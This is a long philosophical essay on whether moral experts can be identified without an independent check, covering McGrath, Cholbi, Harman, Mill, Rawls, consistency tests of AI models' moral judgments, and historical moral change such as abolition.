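Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can use it without having the expert's knowledge, because anyone can check some of the expert's past answers. In his example, an astronomer in 2000 predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Most people in 2000 can only guess whether the prediction is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can look up and see. Similarly, someone who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can tell that it is working again.

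Track records also give weight to the other kinds of evidence. Once laypeople confirm that some astronomers can predict eclipses, they have reason to trust the students those astronomers trained and the colleagues they recommend. If outsiders cannot confirm anyone's record in a field, credentials in that field show only that its members approve of one another.

### McGrath's argument

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2008 that people cannot identify moral experts in this way. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, reconstructs her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

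1. People do not know that their view is right if others disagree and they have no more reason to suspect a mistake on the other side than on their own.
2. They would have such a reason if nearly everyone else, or the experts, agreed with them.
3. On questions such as abortion, the death penalty and eating meat, no view has nearly everyone's agreement.
4. To recognize an expert, people need an independent check on that person's judgments.
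5. The weather provides a check on weather forecasters, but people can test a supposed moral expert only against other moral judgments, which are also in dispute.
6. People therefore cannot tell who the moral experts are, so they cannot appeal to them for support.
7. So they do not know that their views on these questions are right.

McGrath supports the first step with the example of two friends who remember different departure times for a train. If neither has any reason to think the other more careless, neither knows when the train leaves. The second step keeps the argument from applying to everything people disagree about. Some people deny evolution, but biologists' agreement is a good reason to think the deniers are mistaken.

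Moral experts may exist even if ethics has no independent check. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath compares Peter Singer, who judges acts by their consequences, with Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant. One of them may well be more reliable, but anyone trying to work out which has to rely on their own moral judgment. Someone with a poor sense of direction can still find a good guide by noticing who gets lost, but someone with poor moral judgment will probably choose an adviser who shares it. McGrath considers this a difference of degree, since unrest might be some evidence that a society is unjust, and moral experts might be easier to identify if moral theorists all came to agree.

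McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) starts from how people react to moral advice. Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, some people should be better than others at discovering these facts, and taking their word should be no stranger than taking a geographer's word about where Tartu is. But taking someone's word on a moral question does seem strange, as in McGrath's example of a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is wrong purely because his wife says so.

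*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that taking someone's word on a moral question looks odd because people regard one another as roughly equal judges of morality. The lack of an independent check would help to explain why they do, since nobody can point to a record of being right more often. But it probably doesn't fully explain the oddness because, as the same paper points out, it also seems odd to take someone's word that torturing babies is wrong, although nobody doubts the answer.

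Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's 2008 argument would also undermine knowledge of the earth's age. Some pastors believe the earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older, so they reject the evidence that would show geologists and biologists to be the experts. Cosker-Rowland replies that the pastors' theory adds a supernatural being to explain fossils that an old earth already explains, and that even young-earth believers generally accept that simpler theories are better, other things being equal.

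The objection does show that a check can be independent even if some people refuse to accept it. McGrath defines an independent check as one that is not itself subject to significant controversy. A better definition is a check that people can use without making the kind of judgment in dispute. The weather meets both definitions. A moral case everyone agrees on meets only McGrath's, because anyone who uses it to test an adviser still makes a moral judgment.

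### The credentials problem

In 2007, Michael Cholbi described a related difficulty that he called the credentials problem. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home against his wishes, and asks a supposed moral expert for advice. She can tell whether the adviser is an expert only if she can already tell whether the advice is correct, in which case she hardly needs it.

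Cholbi thinks that someone who gave correct moral advice but felt no motivation to follow it would not be a moral expert. But checking whether the adviser lives by his principles would not solve the woman's problem, because people also live by mistaken principles. If he fails to live by his principles, that is also only weak evidence that he lacks expertise. As McGrath tells Pierson and Gibert, doctors who smoke outside the hospital are still experts on medicine.

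McGrath's argument depends on disagreement, so it would be weaker if moral philosophers came to agree. The credentials problem would remain even if the woman consulted only one adviser and nobody contradicted him. That problem affects only people who lack expertise, whereas McGrath's argument also applies to experts, who may be right without being able to show it.

A patient choosing a doctor faces the same problem but can wait to see whether the treatment works. The woman has no comparable test, unless changes in the lives of people who take moral advice can serve as one. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the best moral theory. If he is right, she would also need to know which theory that is.

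### Whether moral facts explain anything people observe

McGrath and Cholbi ask how to find people who are good at recognizing moral facts. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman raised a more basic doubt about whether moral facts play any part in explaining what anyone observes.

Harman compared two observations. In the first, a physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks that a proton has passed. The best explanation of why she thinks so includes a real proton. In the second, someone turns a corner, sees young people setting fire to a cat and immediately judges the act to be wrong. Harman argued that we can explain this judgment with only what the young people did and the observer's upbringing and psychology, whether or not the act really was wrong. If he is right, no outcome could be evidence of a moral fact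 in the way that the trail is evidence of a proton.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people often, and reasonably, explain events by moral facts. Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did explains why people believe he was depraved. Sturgeon's test is whether people would still have held the belief if the moral fact had been different. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered those murders, and people would not have thought him depraved. This assumes that someone who orders such murders is depraved, but the physicist also assumes a good deal of theory when she interprets the trail.

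Sturgeon's reply is a good defense of the idea that moral facts can explain things, but it does not supply an independent check. Suppose two people disagree about whether a doctor acted wrongly in helping a dying patient to end her life. One thinks the wrongness of the act explains the family's distress, and the other attributes the distress to grief. Each explanation depends on that person's view of the act. If two physicists disagree about whether a proton or an electron left a trail, they can apply a magnetic field and see which way the path curves, relying on theory they both accept.

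### Whether easy cases test judgment on hard ones

People agree about many moral cases, such as torturing someone for fun, and can use these as a partial check. Suppose a careless adviser judges 80% of such cases correctly, a competent one judges 98% correctly, and their errors are independent. The careless adviser's chance of getting 50 cases right in a row is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, while the competent adviser's is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A perfect score is therefore very good evidence that the adviser is not careless.

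Two competent advisers who follow different theories can both get perfect scores on the easy cases, where everyone agrees, and still disagree about a hard one, so the scores give no reason to prefer either adviser. The scores may also make both advisers look better than they are, because philosophers usually adjust their theories until they fit the easy cases.

Success on easy problems predicts success on hard ones when both require the same skill. A child who can add two-digit numbers can probably learn to add five-digit numbers, because the procedure is the same. Moral cases are often hard because they bring into conflict considerations that agree in easy cases. Torturing someone for fun causes suffering and violates the victim's rights, so an adviser who cares about only one of these will still condemn it. Killing one patient to give his organs to five others could reduce the number of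 deaths but would violate his rights. Judging this case requires weighing one consideration against the other, a skill that the torture case does not test.

Similarly, KataGo's weakness with rings of stones did not show in ordinary games, but people could discover it because Go games have results.

Disagreements that two people have since resolved are a better test. In a passage that Pierson and Gibert quote, McGrath imagines that she has often disagreed with someone and, after more thought or experience, usually come to agree with them. She might then reasonably expect to be wrong in their current disagreements. This is closer to the eclipse example, because the other person took a position before the check. But the check is still McGrath's own later moral judgment, and the other person could have persuaded her without being right.

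### Checking reasoning and facts instead of verdicts

Other philosophers argue that people can identify moral experts by their abilities. Singer suggests looking for people who reason well, understand moral concepts and theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. Eric Vogelstein argues that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal.

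Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, supports this approach with an ordinary experience. Someone who is deciding how much to give to charity may collect information, compare similar cases, look for bias in her own thinking and discuss the question with friends. She does this because she expects to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers spend longer on such questions, know more of the arguments and face expert criticism, so Lohmar concludes that they are more reliable than the average person. He starts with future selves because, as Julia Driver suggested in 2006, people may resist the idea of moral experts for fear of losing control over their own decisions, but few worry about losing control to a better-informed version of themselves.

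This is a good reason to expect fewer factual errors and contradictions, which anyone can check for without making a moral judgment. It is weaker evidence that an adviser's conclusions are right. McGrath objects that an attentive student on an introductory ethics course would meet Singer's criteria, and that professors who meet them far better still disagree. If philosophers divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are right, so as a group they do no better on that question than people who toss a coin.

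Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014) answers McGrath without trying to identify experts. It accepts that ethics has no independent check but argues that people can still find reasons to suspect one side of a dispute. McGrath had already made a similar concession in her reply to King's *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (2011), which argued that the key premise of her argument was poorly supported and probably false. She accepted that opponents of slavery had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their critics' judgment.

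Sherman proposes that people may claim an advantage over their opponents under three conditions: most people who have an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage, those who lack it would probably have to admit that they lack it if they thought about it, and there is a plausible explanation of why they have not noticed. He applies these conditions to same-sex marriage and equality between men and women. He suggests that many opponents of these refuse to consider that they might be wrong, prefer whatever is familiar, or have not learned about common errors of reasoning. He does not count the moving sermons he has heard at his own church as an advantage, because his opponents would call them indoctrination.

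Sherman admits he has no hard evidence of how common these faults are on either side. But researchers could collect such evidence without making moral judgments, and then see which view prevails among people who are relatively free of the faults. For example, he suspects that some people oppose physician-assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own death. If so, people who have to face death should be more likely to approve of it, other things being equal. A survey could test this prediction, but it could not show that approval is correct, because an opponent could reply that fear of suffering distorts dying patients' judgment. The method is most convincing when only one side has an obvious source of bias, as with the slave trade.

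### Whether mathematics has the same problem

Mathematicians also check their judgments against other mathematical judgments. Nobody can observe that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If we should doubt moral judgments because they can be tested only against one another, it might seem that we should doubt mathematical judgments too.

According to a 2015 comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, mathematicians agree about an enormous number of claims and disagree about very few, while the reverse is true of moral philosophers. Agreement alone would be weak evidence, since a whole profession can share a mistake, but mathematicians can also prove their claims. For example, they can prove that no finite list contains every prime. Multiplying all the primes on a finite list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors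 are not on the list. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find a faulty step, and each step is simple enough for a non-expert to check. If a proof is too long for a non-expert to check, mathematicians can write it in a formal language and have a computer check it.

Some mathematical claims also have consequences that people can observe. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a question about a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to reveal a goat. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right a third of the time, so if the host always reveals a goat and offers the switch, switching wins the other two-thirds. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to say she was wrong. According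 to Cosker-Rowland, the controversy faded only after she and the magazine combined the results of about 1,000 school experiments, which showed that she was right. Even if each experiment had been a single game, switching should win about 667 times, far more than the 500 her critics would expect if both doors were equally likely. Harman saw another difference from ethics, that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral principles.

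A counterexample can expose a bad form of argument to someone who has never studied logic, even though testing reasoning requires reasoning and so looks even more circular. For example, all dogs are animals and all cats are animals, but it does not follow that all dogs are cats.

Proof cannot settle which axioms to start from. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. Mathematicians who still want to know whether it is true have to argue about which further axioms to accept, which puts them in much the same position as moral philosophers.

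Disputes about starting points arise much sooner in ethics than in mathematics. Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, and concluded that people in rich countries ought to give away much of their money. A critic can agree that the conclusion follows and reject the principle because it demands too much. A mathematician who rejected an axiom because she disliked a theorem would also lose many other results that depend on it, but Singer's critic can replace his principle with a weaker one and keep most of her other moral views. The argument shows that she can't accept the principle and reject the conclusion, but she needs moral judgment to decide whether to accept both or reject the principle.

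## Possible stand-ins in ethics for a game result or a patient's outcome

### What happens to people who take the advice

Suppose the woman deciding about her father's nursing home lives in a community where people know one another's business, so she can ask what happened to others who followed the same adviser. A proposal known as Feedback treats what happened to them as the kind of independent check that McGrath thought ethics lacked. If someone's life improves after they start following the advice, and nothing else important has changed, their neighbors can infer that the advice was correct. If an adviser is correct in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that she has moral knowledge.

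Suppose a man has not spoken to his brother for years because of a quarrel over their mother's house. An adviser tells him to apologize and give up his claim. He does, the brothers make up, and he sleeps better and drinks less. His neighbors can see all these results even if they could not have said who was right about the house.

Now suppose the man asks whether he must tell the buyer of his car that the brakes are faulty, and the adviser says no. The man gets a good price and pays off his debts. The brakes later fail and the buyer crashes, but the buyer lives in another city, so the man never hears about it. His neighbors see only that he is better off, so this advice also looks good to them.

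Defenders of Feedback accept that what benefits a person often differs from what is morally right. They can reply that only certain improvements count, and that neighbors know enough to exclude money made by cheating a stranger. The proposal openly relies on some moral reasoning, but this reasoning is so elementary that people would still need experts for harder questions.

This reply works for the car, because nearly everyone condemns the sale. It works less well when people disagree about whether anyone else has a claim. A couple might follow advice to keep eating meat, or to end a pregnancy, and live contentedly afterwards. Their contentment counts in the adviser's favor only if they did not wrong the animal or the fetus, and whether they would was the question they had asked the adviser to answer.

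Judging advisers by results also takes more cases than a village can supply. People often ask for advice when things are going badly, and many would have recovered anyway. Suppose 70% would be happier a year later without advice, and good advice raises that to 80%. The difference between a good adviser and one whose advice has no effect would reach twice its standard error only after each had advised about 150 people. Even professionals may not learn how their advice turned out. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that hospital ethics consultants can become experts, but that a first step is to understand how their working environment affects the feedback they get.

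### The welfare of everyone affected

Counting the harm to the buyer would have shown that the advice about the car was bad. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, proposed counting the effects on everyone. He wrote in 1776 that the measure of right and wrong was the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

Researchers can measure parts of welfare, for example by counting deaths or asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. But people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about what was right. Suppose a town of 1,000 people argues about a new night-time freight route. Surveys show that 900 residents gained 0.2 points each on a ten-point scale of satisfaction, because goods became cheaper, while the 100 who live beside the road lost 1.5 points each. The total rose by 180 − 150 = 30 points, so by Bentham's standard the route was right. Someone who thinks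 losses should count double gets 180 − 300 = −120 and concludes that it was wrong. Another resident thinks the town had no right to ruin 100 people's sleep for cheaper goods, whatever the total.

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that anyone could do this kind of sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that pleasures do not divide into identical units, because they depend on how people understand what they are enjoying. He also pointed out that good and bad people enjoy different things. A researcher therefore has to make a moral decision about whether a bully's enjoyment counts.

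Utilitarians can reply that nearly everyone thinks welfare matters to some extent, so people should at least approve of an act that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. But people can disagree even about such an act. Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will scatter his ashes at a distant lake. Instead, she scatters them in her garden and gives the fare to charity, and nobody finds out. No living person is worse off, yet many people would think she did wrong. Measuring welfare more carefully could not show whether they are right.

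If a moral expert has to know the best moral theory, as Cholbi argues, using welfare to identify experts instead would not help. An adviser whose clients and their neighbors all flourish would pass a utilitarian's test, but a Kantian could reject that test.

Welfare data are more useful when one side has made a claim about welfare. Researchers can use them to check a father's claim that strict punishment makes children happier in the long run, but not a claim that badly behaved children deserve it.

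### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "different experiments of living" so that people could test the worth of ways of life in practice. He also counted custom as evidence, but only as a presumption, because earlier generations may have had too narrow an experience or misinterpreted it, and what suited them may not suit someone with a different character.

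The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life was an experiment of this kind (Schliesser 2024, *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*). Mill had absorbed utilitarianism during years of study under his father's strict daily supervision. At twenty he had what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* calls a "mental crisis". He asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realized he would not. On Anderson's reading, a conception of the good passes the test if the person finds it compelling and it can explain both the crisis and the recovery. Bentham's theory failed the test because it offered Mill no remedy.

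Mill recovered with the help of new friends, including Samuel Coleridge, and came to value feeling and culture more. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he never renounced the utilitarian tradition. He kept happiness as the standard but changed his mind about what makes people happy, so the crisis mainly corrected a view about psychology. He had also been overworked since childhood, which might have caused a breakdown whatever moral theory he held.

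Another philosopher, Ryan Muldoon, extends Mill's idea to groups that try out principles together over a long time. Schliesser applies this to New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen postponed child labor so that children could get an education, and he improved his workers' housing. The village made him a lot of money, and he concluded that his principles, which were close to Bentham's, were "universal". But he did not publish data that others could use to check his results. He also had the villagers taught his principles from an early age, so if they were content with life in New Lanark, that may only show that the teaching worked.

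Mill and the children of New Lanark grew up on roughly Benthamite principles. Anderson takes Mill's experience as evidence against Bentham, but Owen thought the village's success supported ideas like Bentham's.

In a comment on Schliesser's post, a reader objects that people can use trial and error to find the means to a goal but not to decide which goal to have. Against this kind of objection, Dewey argued that people do not fully understand a goal until they know what it takes to reach it. In one example, a walker who wants to get to a lake comes to a ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, and she has poor balance. She decides that the lake is not worth a serious injury, so thinking about the means has changed her goal. But it changed because she already cared about her safety, and a bolder walker who knew the same facts might cross. Dewey accepted that people have to hold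 some values fixed while they deliberate, although they can question those values at other times.

Dewey judged a solution by whether it solved the problem as the people involved described it, but in a moral dispute they may disagree about what the problem is. If a mill owner thinks the problem is disorder and his workers think it is low pay, a new rule may solve his problem but not theirs.

Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk and "short of injury to others" limits the method further. Volunteers can find out whether they like living without private property, but not whether it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot. Even if a town did this and lived comfortably afterwards, that would not show that the punishment was right.

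### Later regret or endorsement

Another possible test is whether people approve of their choices afterwards, when they know more. Mill used a version of this test in *Utilitarianism*, where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both.

Suppose the woman moves her father into the nursing home and two years later is glad she did. By then she has gone back to work, made new friends and come to think that adults owe their parents less than she used to believe. If she had kept him at home, she might have come to value caring for him and been just as glad. Either way, she would be judging the choice by standards she acquired as a result of it. Her approval cannot show that the nursing home was right if she would also have approved of the opposite choice.

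This may be a common problem, since Dewey thought that people's conduct helps to form their character. A trial would not remove it, even if researchers could assign families at random. Suppose 90% of the families assigned to nursing homes approved two years later, compared with 60% of those assigned to care at home. Randomization would make it unlikely that the two groups had differed from the start. But the researchers still could not tell whether nursing homes were the better option or had changed people's standards more than home care did, and they would also have to ask the parents.

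Regret is better evidence when it goes against a person's interests and habits. A man who got rich by selling worthless insurance to pensioners has a strong motive to think well of what he did. If he later condemns it and gives the money back, self-interest does not explain the change, and he knows more about the business than most of his critics.

His regret is still a moral judgment, though, and other people change in the opposite direction. Someone may give away an inheritance at twenty and decide at fifty that this was foolish, even though she has lived happily without the money. To decide whether she has become wiser or only less generous, we need a view about how generous people should be.

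### Agreement under ideal conditions

Real people may be biased, ignorant of relevant facts or changed by their own choices. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed judging acts by the reactions of an ideal observer instead. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone feels, has no personal stake and is consistent. Roughly, an act is right if this observer would approve of it.

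Firth described the observer without using moral terms, so his standard does not assume an answer to the dispute. But nobody can consult the observer. If the woman's brother thinks their father should stay at home, she and her brother can both accept Firth's definition and each claim that the observer would agree with them.

John Rawls described a procedure that people can at least begin. Someone starts with the moral judgments she is most confident about and looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, until her principles and judgments all fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

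Singer and the critic who finds his principle too demanding could both reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit their judgments about particular cases, and still disagree about how much people should give away. Rawls left open whether everyone who completed the process would arrive at the same principles. It is also hard to know when the process is complete, because a new case may conflict with the principles a person has settled on. Dewey thought moral inquiry never ends, since circumstances change and people imagine new ways to live.

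A defender of ideal conditions can reply that people can get closer to them without reaching them. If people who disagree learn the facts, listen to everyone affected and have nothing to gain, and their views then converge, that may indicate what an ideal observer would conclude. Chess players reason similarly when they trust an engine more after a longer search, even in positions where nobody knows the perfect move.

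But chess players have evidence for that inference, because researchers have compared engines with tablebases, which give the correct result for endgame positions, and found that search reduces mistakes. Nobody has a list of an ideal observer's verdicts to compare with people's views before and after reflection. Cases such as torturing someone for fun don't help, because people already agree about them before they reflect. So when reflection brings people's views closer together, we can't tell whether it has also brought them closer to the truth.

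### Consistency

People can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check does not show which.

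Researchers tested the chess engine Leela on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), Leela's evaluations of the original and the rotated or reflected position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Across the checks on Leela, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

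They also asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. In 10.9% of pairs, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Instructing the model to consider both questions together reduced that to 2.9%. But the model became less consistent when questions were reworded, with its forecast changing by more than 20 points on 17.3% of questions, up from 12.5%.

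In an experiment closer to ethics, Fluri and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed their criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. These answers are inconsistent only if a worse record should never help a suspect. Nearly everyone would accept that, but it is a premise about how courts should treat people, whereas the chess check follows from the rules of the game. A strict judge could also remove the inconsistency by refusing bail both times, and a lenient one by granting it.

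Testing for transitivity requires less moral agreement. If lying is worse than stealing, and stealing is worse than breaking a promise, then lying must be worse than breaking a promise. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is always transitive. The usual reply is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what he started with and less money.

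Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five language models for transitivity. They asked each model which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The seven principles form 21 pairs. Each model judged six sets of acts in two orders, making 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

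In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce a ranking in only about 1 set in 416. But the models gave every chosen answer a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two acts in each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok moved physical harm from the worst violation to second from last.

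When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 of its sets, these failures disappeared for four of the five models. Those four then had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. An invented example shows how averaging can remove the failures. Each figure is the chance that a model judges the first act to be worse.

| | First set | Second set | Average |
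|---|---|---|---|
| Lying or stealing | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Stealing or breaking a promise | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Lying or breaking a promise | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually judges lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than lying. These judgments form a circle, and in the second set all three are reversed. The averages still give a clear ranking, with lying worst, that the model followed in neither set.

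The models in the study had to answer without reasoning first, so they might be more consistent in ordinary use. People's moral judgments also change with the order of the options, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are more sensitive to the order than people are.

Even perfect transitivity would be weak evidence of good moral judgment. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven principles, and all of them are transitive. A program that always condemned the violation of whichever principle came first in the alphabet would pass the test in both orders, with complete confidence. Further checks could rule out some rankings. Requiring physical harm to rank as worse than disloyalty, for example, would exclude half of them, but that requirement is itself a moral judgment.

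### Which candidates are independent of moral judgment

| Candidate | Can people collect the evidence without making a moral judgment? | What moral judgment remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in advisees' lives | Mostly | Which changes count, and what the advisees owed to others |
| Everyone's welfare | Yes, as far as they can measure it | Whose welfare counts, how to combine it and whether anything else matters |
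| Experiments in living | Partly, since anyone can see whether a group keeps to its principles | Whether its way of life is good, and fair to outsiders |
| Later regret or endorsement | No | Whether the person's later standards are better than the earlier ones |
| Ideal observer | Nobody can collect it | What the observer would approve of |
| Reflective equilibrium | No | Which judgments to start from and which to revise |
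| Consistency | Yes, if the check is purely logical | Which of the conflicting answers to give up |

Measurements of welfare and purely logical checks depend least on moral judgment. Welfare measurements can settle a dispute between people who already accept welfare as the standard. A contradiction is a problem whatever standard people accept, but they can usually remove it in more than one way.

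Feedback and experiments in living start from facts that anyone can observe, but someone must eventually judge whether those facts are good. Appealing to an ideal observer postpones that judgment indefinitely. Regret and reflective equilibrium replace one moral judgment with another, made later or more carefully, much as adjudication does in medicine. The later judgment may well be better. When the eye specialists overruled their own majority vote, one of them could often point to a red dot that the others had missed. A second look at a moral question can likewise uncover an overlooked fact or a contradiction, but two people may still disagree when neither has overlooked anything.

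## Moral change over history as a delayed verdict

A radiologist who sees a tumor that her colleagues miss may have to wait two years for a scan to prove her right. Moral judgments may also be confirmed late. Most free people in the British colonies of the 1730s accepted slavery, and nearly everyone today condemns it, so the few who condemned it then resemble the radiologist. If later generations can settle moral disputes as later scans settle diagnoses, people can recognize a good moral judge afterwards and test a method of moral judgment on old disputes before trusting it with new ones.

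When someone's moral judgment is ahead of their time, their contemporaries rate it poorly. *Token and taboo*, an essay about moral reasoning in language models, points out that in America in 1850 it would have been taboo to say there is nothing wrong with interracial relationships. Labelers at the time would have marked that answer wrong, and a model trained on their labels would have learned not to give it.

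### Dissenters and reformers

Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, published a book in 1737 that called slave-owning Quakers apostates. The next year, at a Quaker meeting, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that hid a bladder of red juice, spattering the people near him with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. In 1758, a few months before he died, the Quakers of the Philadelphia region decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

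Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay in about 1785 on sex between men, which English law then punished with death. He asked what harm it did, found none to people who consented, and argued that other people's disgust was no reason to punish them. He never published the essay, and it first appeared in full in 1978, eleven years after England and Wales legalised such acts between consenting men in private.

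The eugenicists of the early twentieth century also thought they were ahead of their time. They wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in the case of Carrie Buck. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws, which most people now consider a grave wrong. But an observer in 1927 might well have thought the eugenicists were being proved right.

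Later evidence settled part of that dispute. The Court's opinion counted Buck, her mother and her daughter as three generations of "imbeciles", but the daughter later made her school's honor roll. Geneticists also learned that inheritance is far more complicated than the eugenicists had assumed. We can check these facts without making a moral judgment, but they can't settle whether a state may sterilize people against their will when its genetics is correct.

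### Convergence across societies

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes the most ambitious case for trusting later moral views over earlier ones. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies are converging on liberal values because those values are correct. By liberal values he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has now outlawed slavery. Attitudes to war, torture, execution, colonies, racial segregation, democracy and votes for women have also become more liberal.

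Huemer thinks these changes cannot be due to chance, because they fit together, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every country. He compares them with the history of science, in which societies began with very different beliefs about the earth or disease and gradually came to agree.

In Huemer's account, moral progress happens in small steps because few people can see far beyond the norms of their own society, but some can see slightly beyond them. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but would not extend toleration to atheists, and a later generation that took his view for granted could go further. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, because they tend to be less biased than their opponents and to hold more influential positions. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people will probably come to see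 that it is unjust and abolish it, even if moral facts don't cause anything themselves.

Huemer also considers explanations that don't rely on moral truth. Genetic change is too slow to explain the shift, since explicit racism was respectable in the United States until the 1960s. Wealth and security may make people more liberal, but aristocrats had both and oppressed everyone else. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but then it would be a coincidence that torture and the exclusion of women from voting lost support in the same period.

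These changes would not be a coincidence if they all had a common cause, and Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose one in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people evolved to restrict their moral concern to their own group when they face disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders, and can extend it when life is safer. A society that became safer could then grow more liberal about slaves, foreigners and women at once. Huemer's aristocrats are a weaker counterexample to this theory, because they were rich but lived with plague and war. Buchanan and Powell still regard wider concern as real progress, but their theory could explain the trend even if wider concern were not progress. Hopster (2019) goes further in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, arguing that the historical record fits better with the view that no moral truths exist independently of what people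 think.

The number of countries that agree slavery is wrong is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that lasting campaigns against slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, so abolition depended on circumstances that might not have arisen. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the start of the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. The movement then spread from Britain to the rest of the world, with help from the British Navy. If Brown is right, the countries that later banned slavery did not all reach the same verdict independently.

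Huemer could reply that modern science also spread from a few places. But a student in Cairo who doubts the age of the earth can repeat the measurements, while a student who doubts that slavery is wrong can only make another moral judgment. A better reply is that many enslaved people seem to have condemned slavery independently, since, as Brown notes, they attacked it in many civilizations. On Brown's account, a lasting movement against slavery only once won over people with the power to end it.

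### Whether contest corrects bias

Elizabeth Anderson argues that the powerful were slow to change their moral views because power biases moral reasoning. A slave owner who never has to answer to the people he owns can easily mistake his interests for principles, and arguments alone seldom correct him. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture of hers that opens with John Newton, a religious man who worked in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

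Protest and resistance can do more, because they force the powerful to deal with people whose claims they had ignored. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how local groups in Britain flooded parliament with petitions and boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the movement for a time, but British activists and enslaved people in the colonies kept up the pressure, and Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work after emancipation and so helped shape how others understood freedom. She argues that societies are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can take part.

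A change in moral opinion may count for more if the people affected had a say in it. This test lets us weigh later verdicts without first deciding whether they are right. By that standard, support for eugenics counts for little, because the people states sterilized had almost no voice in the debate. The test is less useful when people disagree about who is entitled to a voice. Animals and fetuses, for example, can't speak for themselves in debates about how much they matter.

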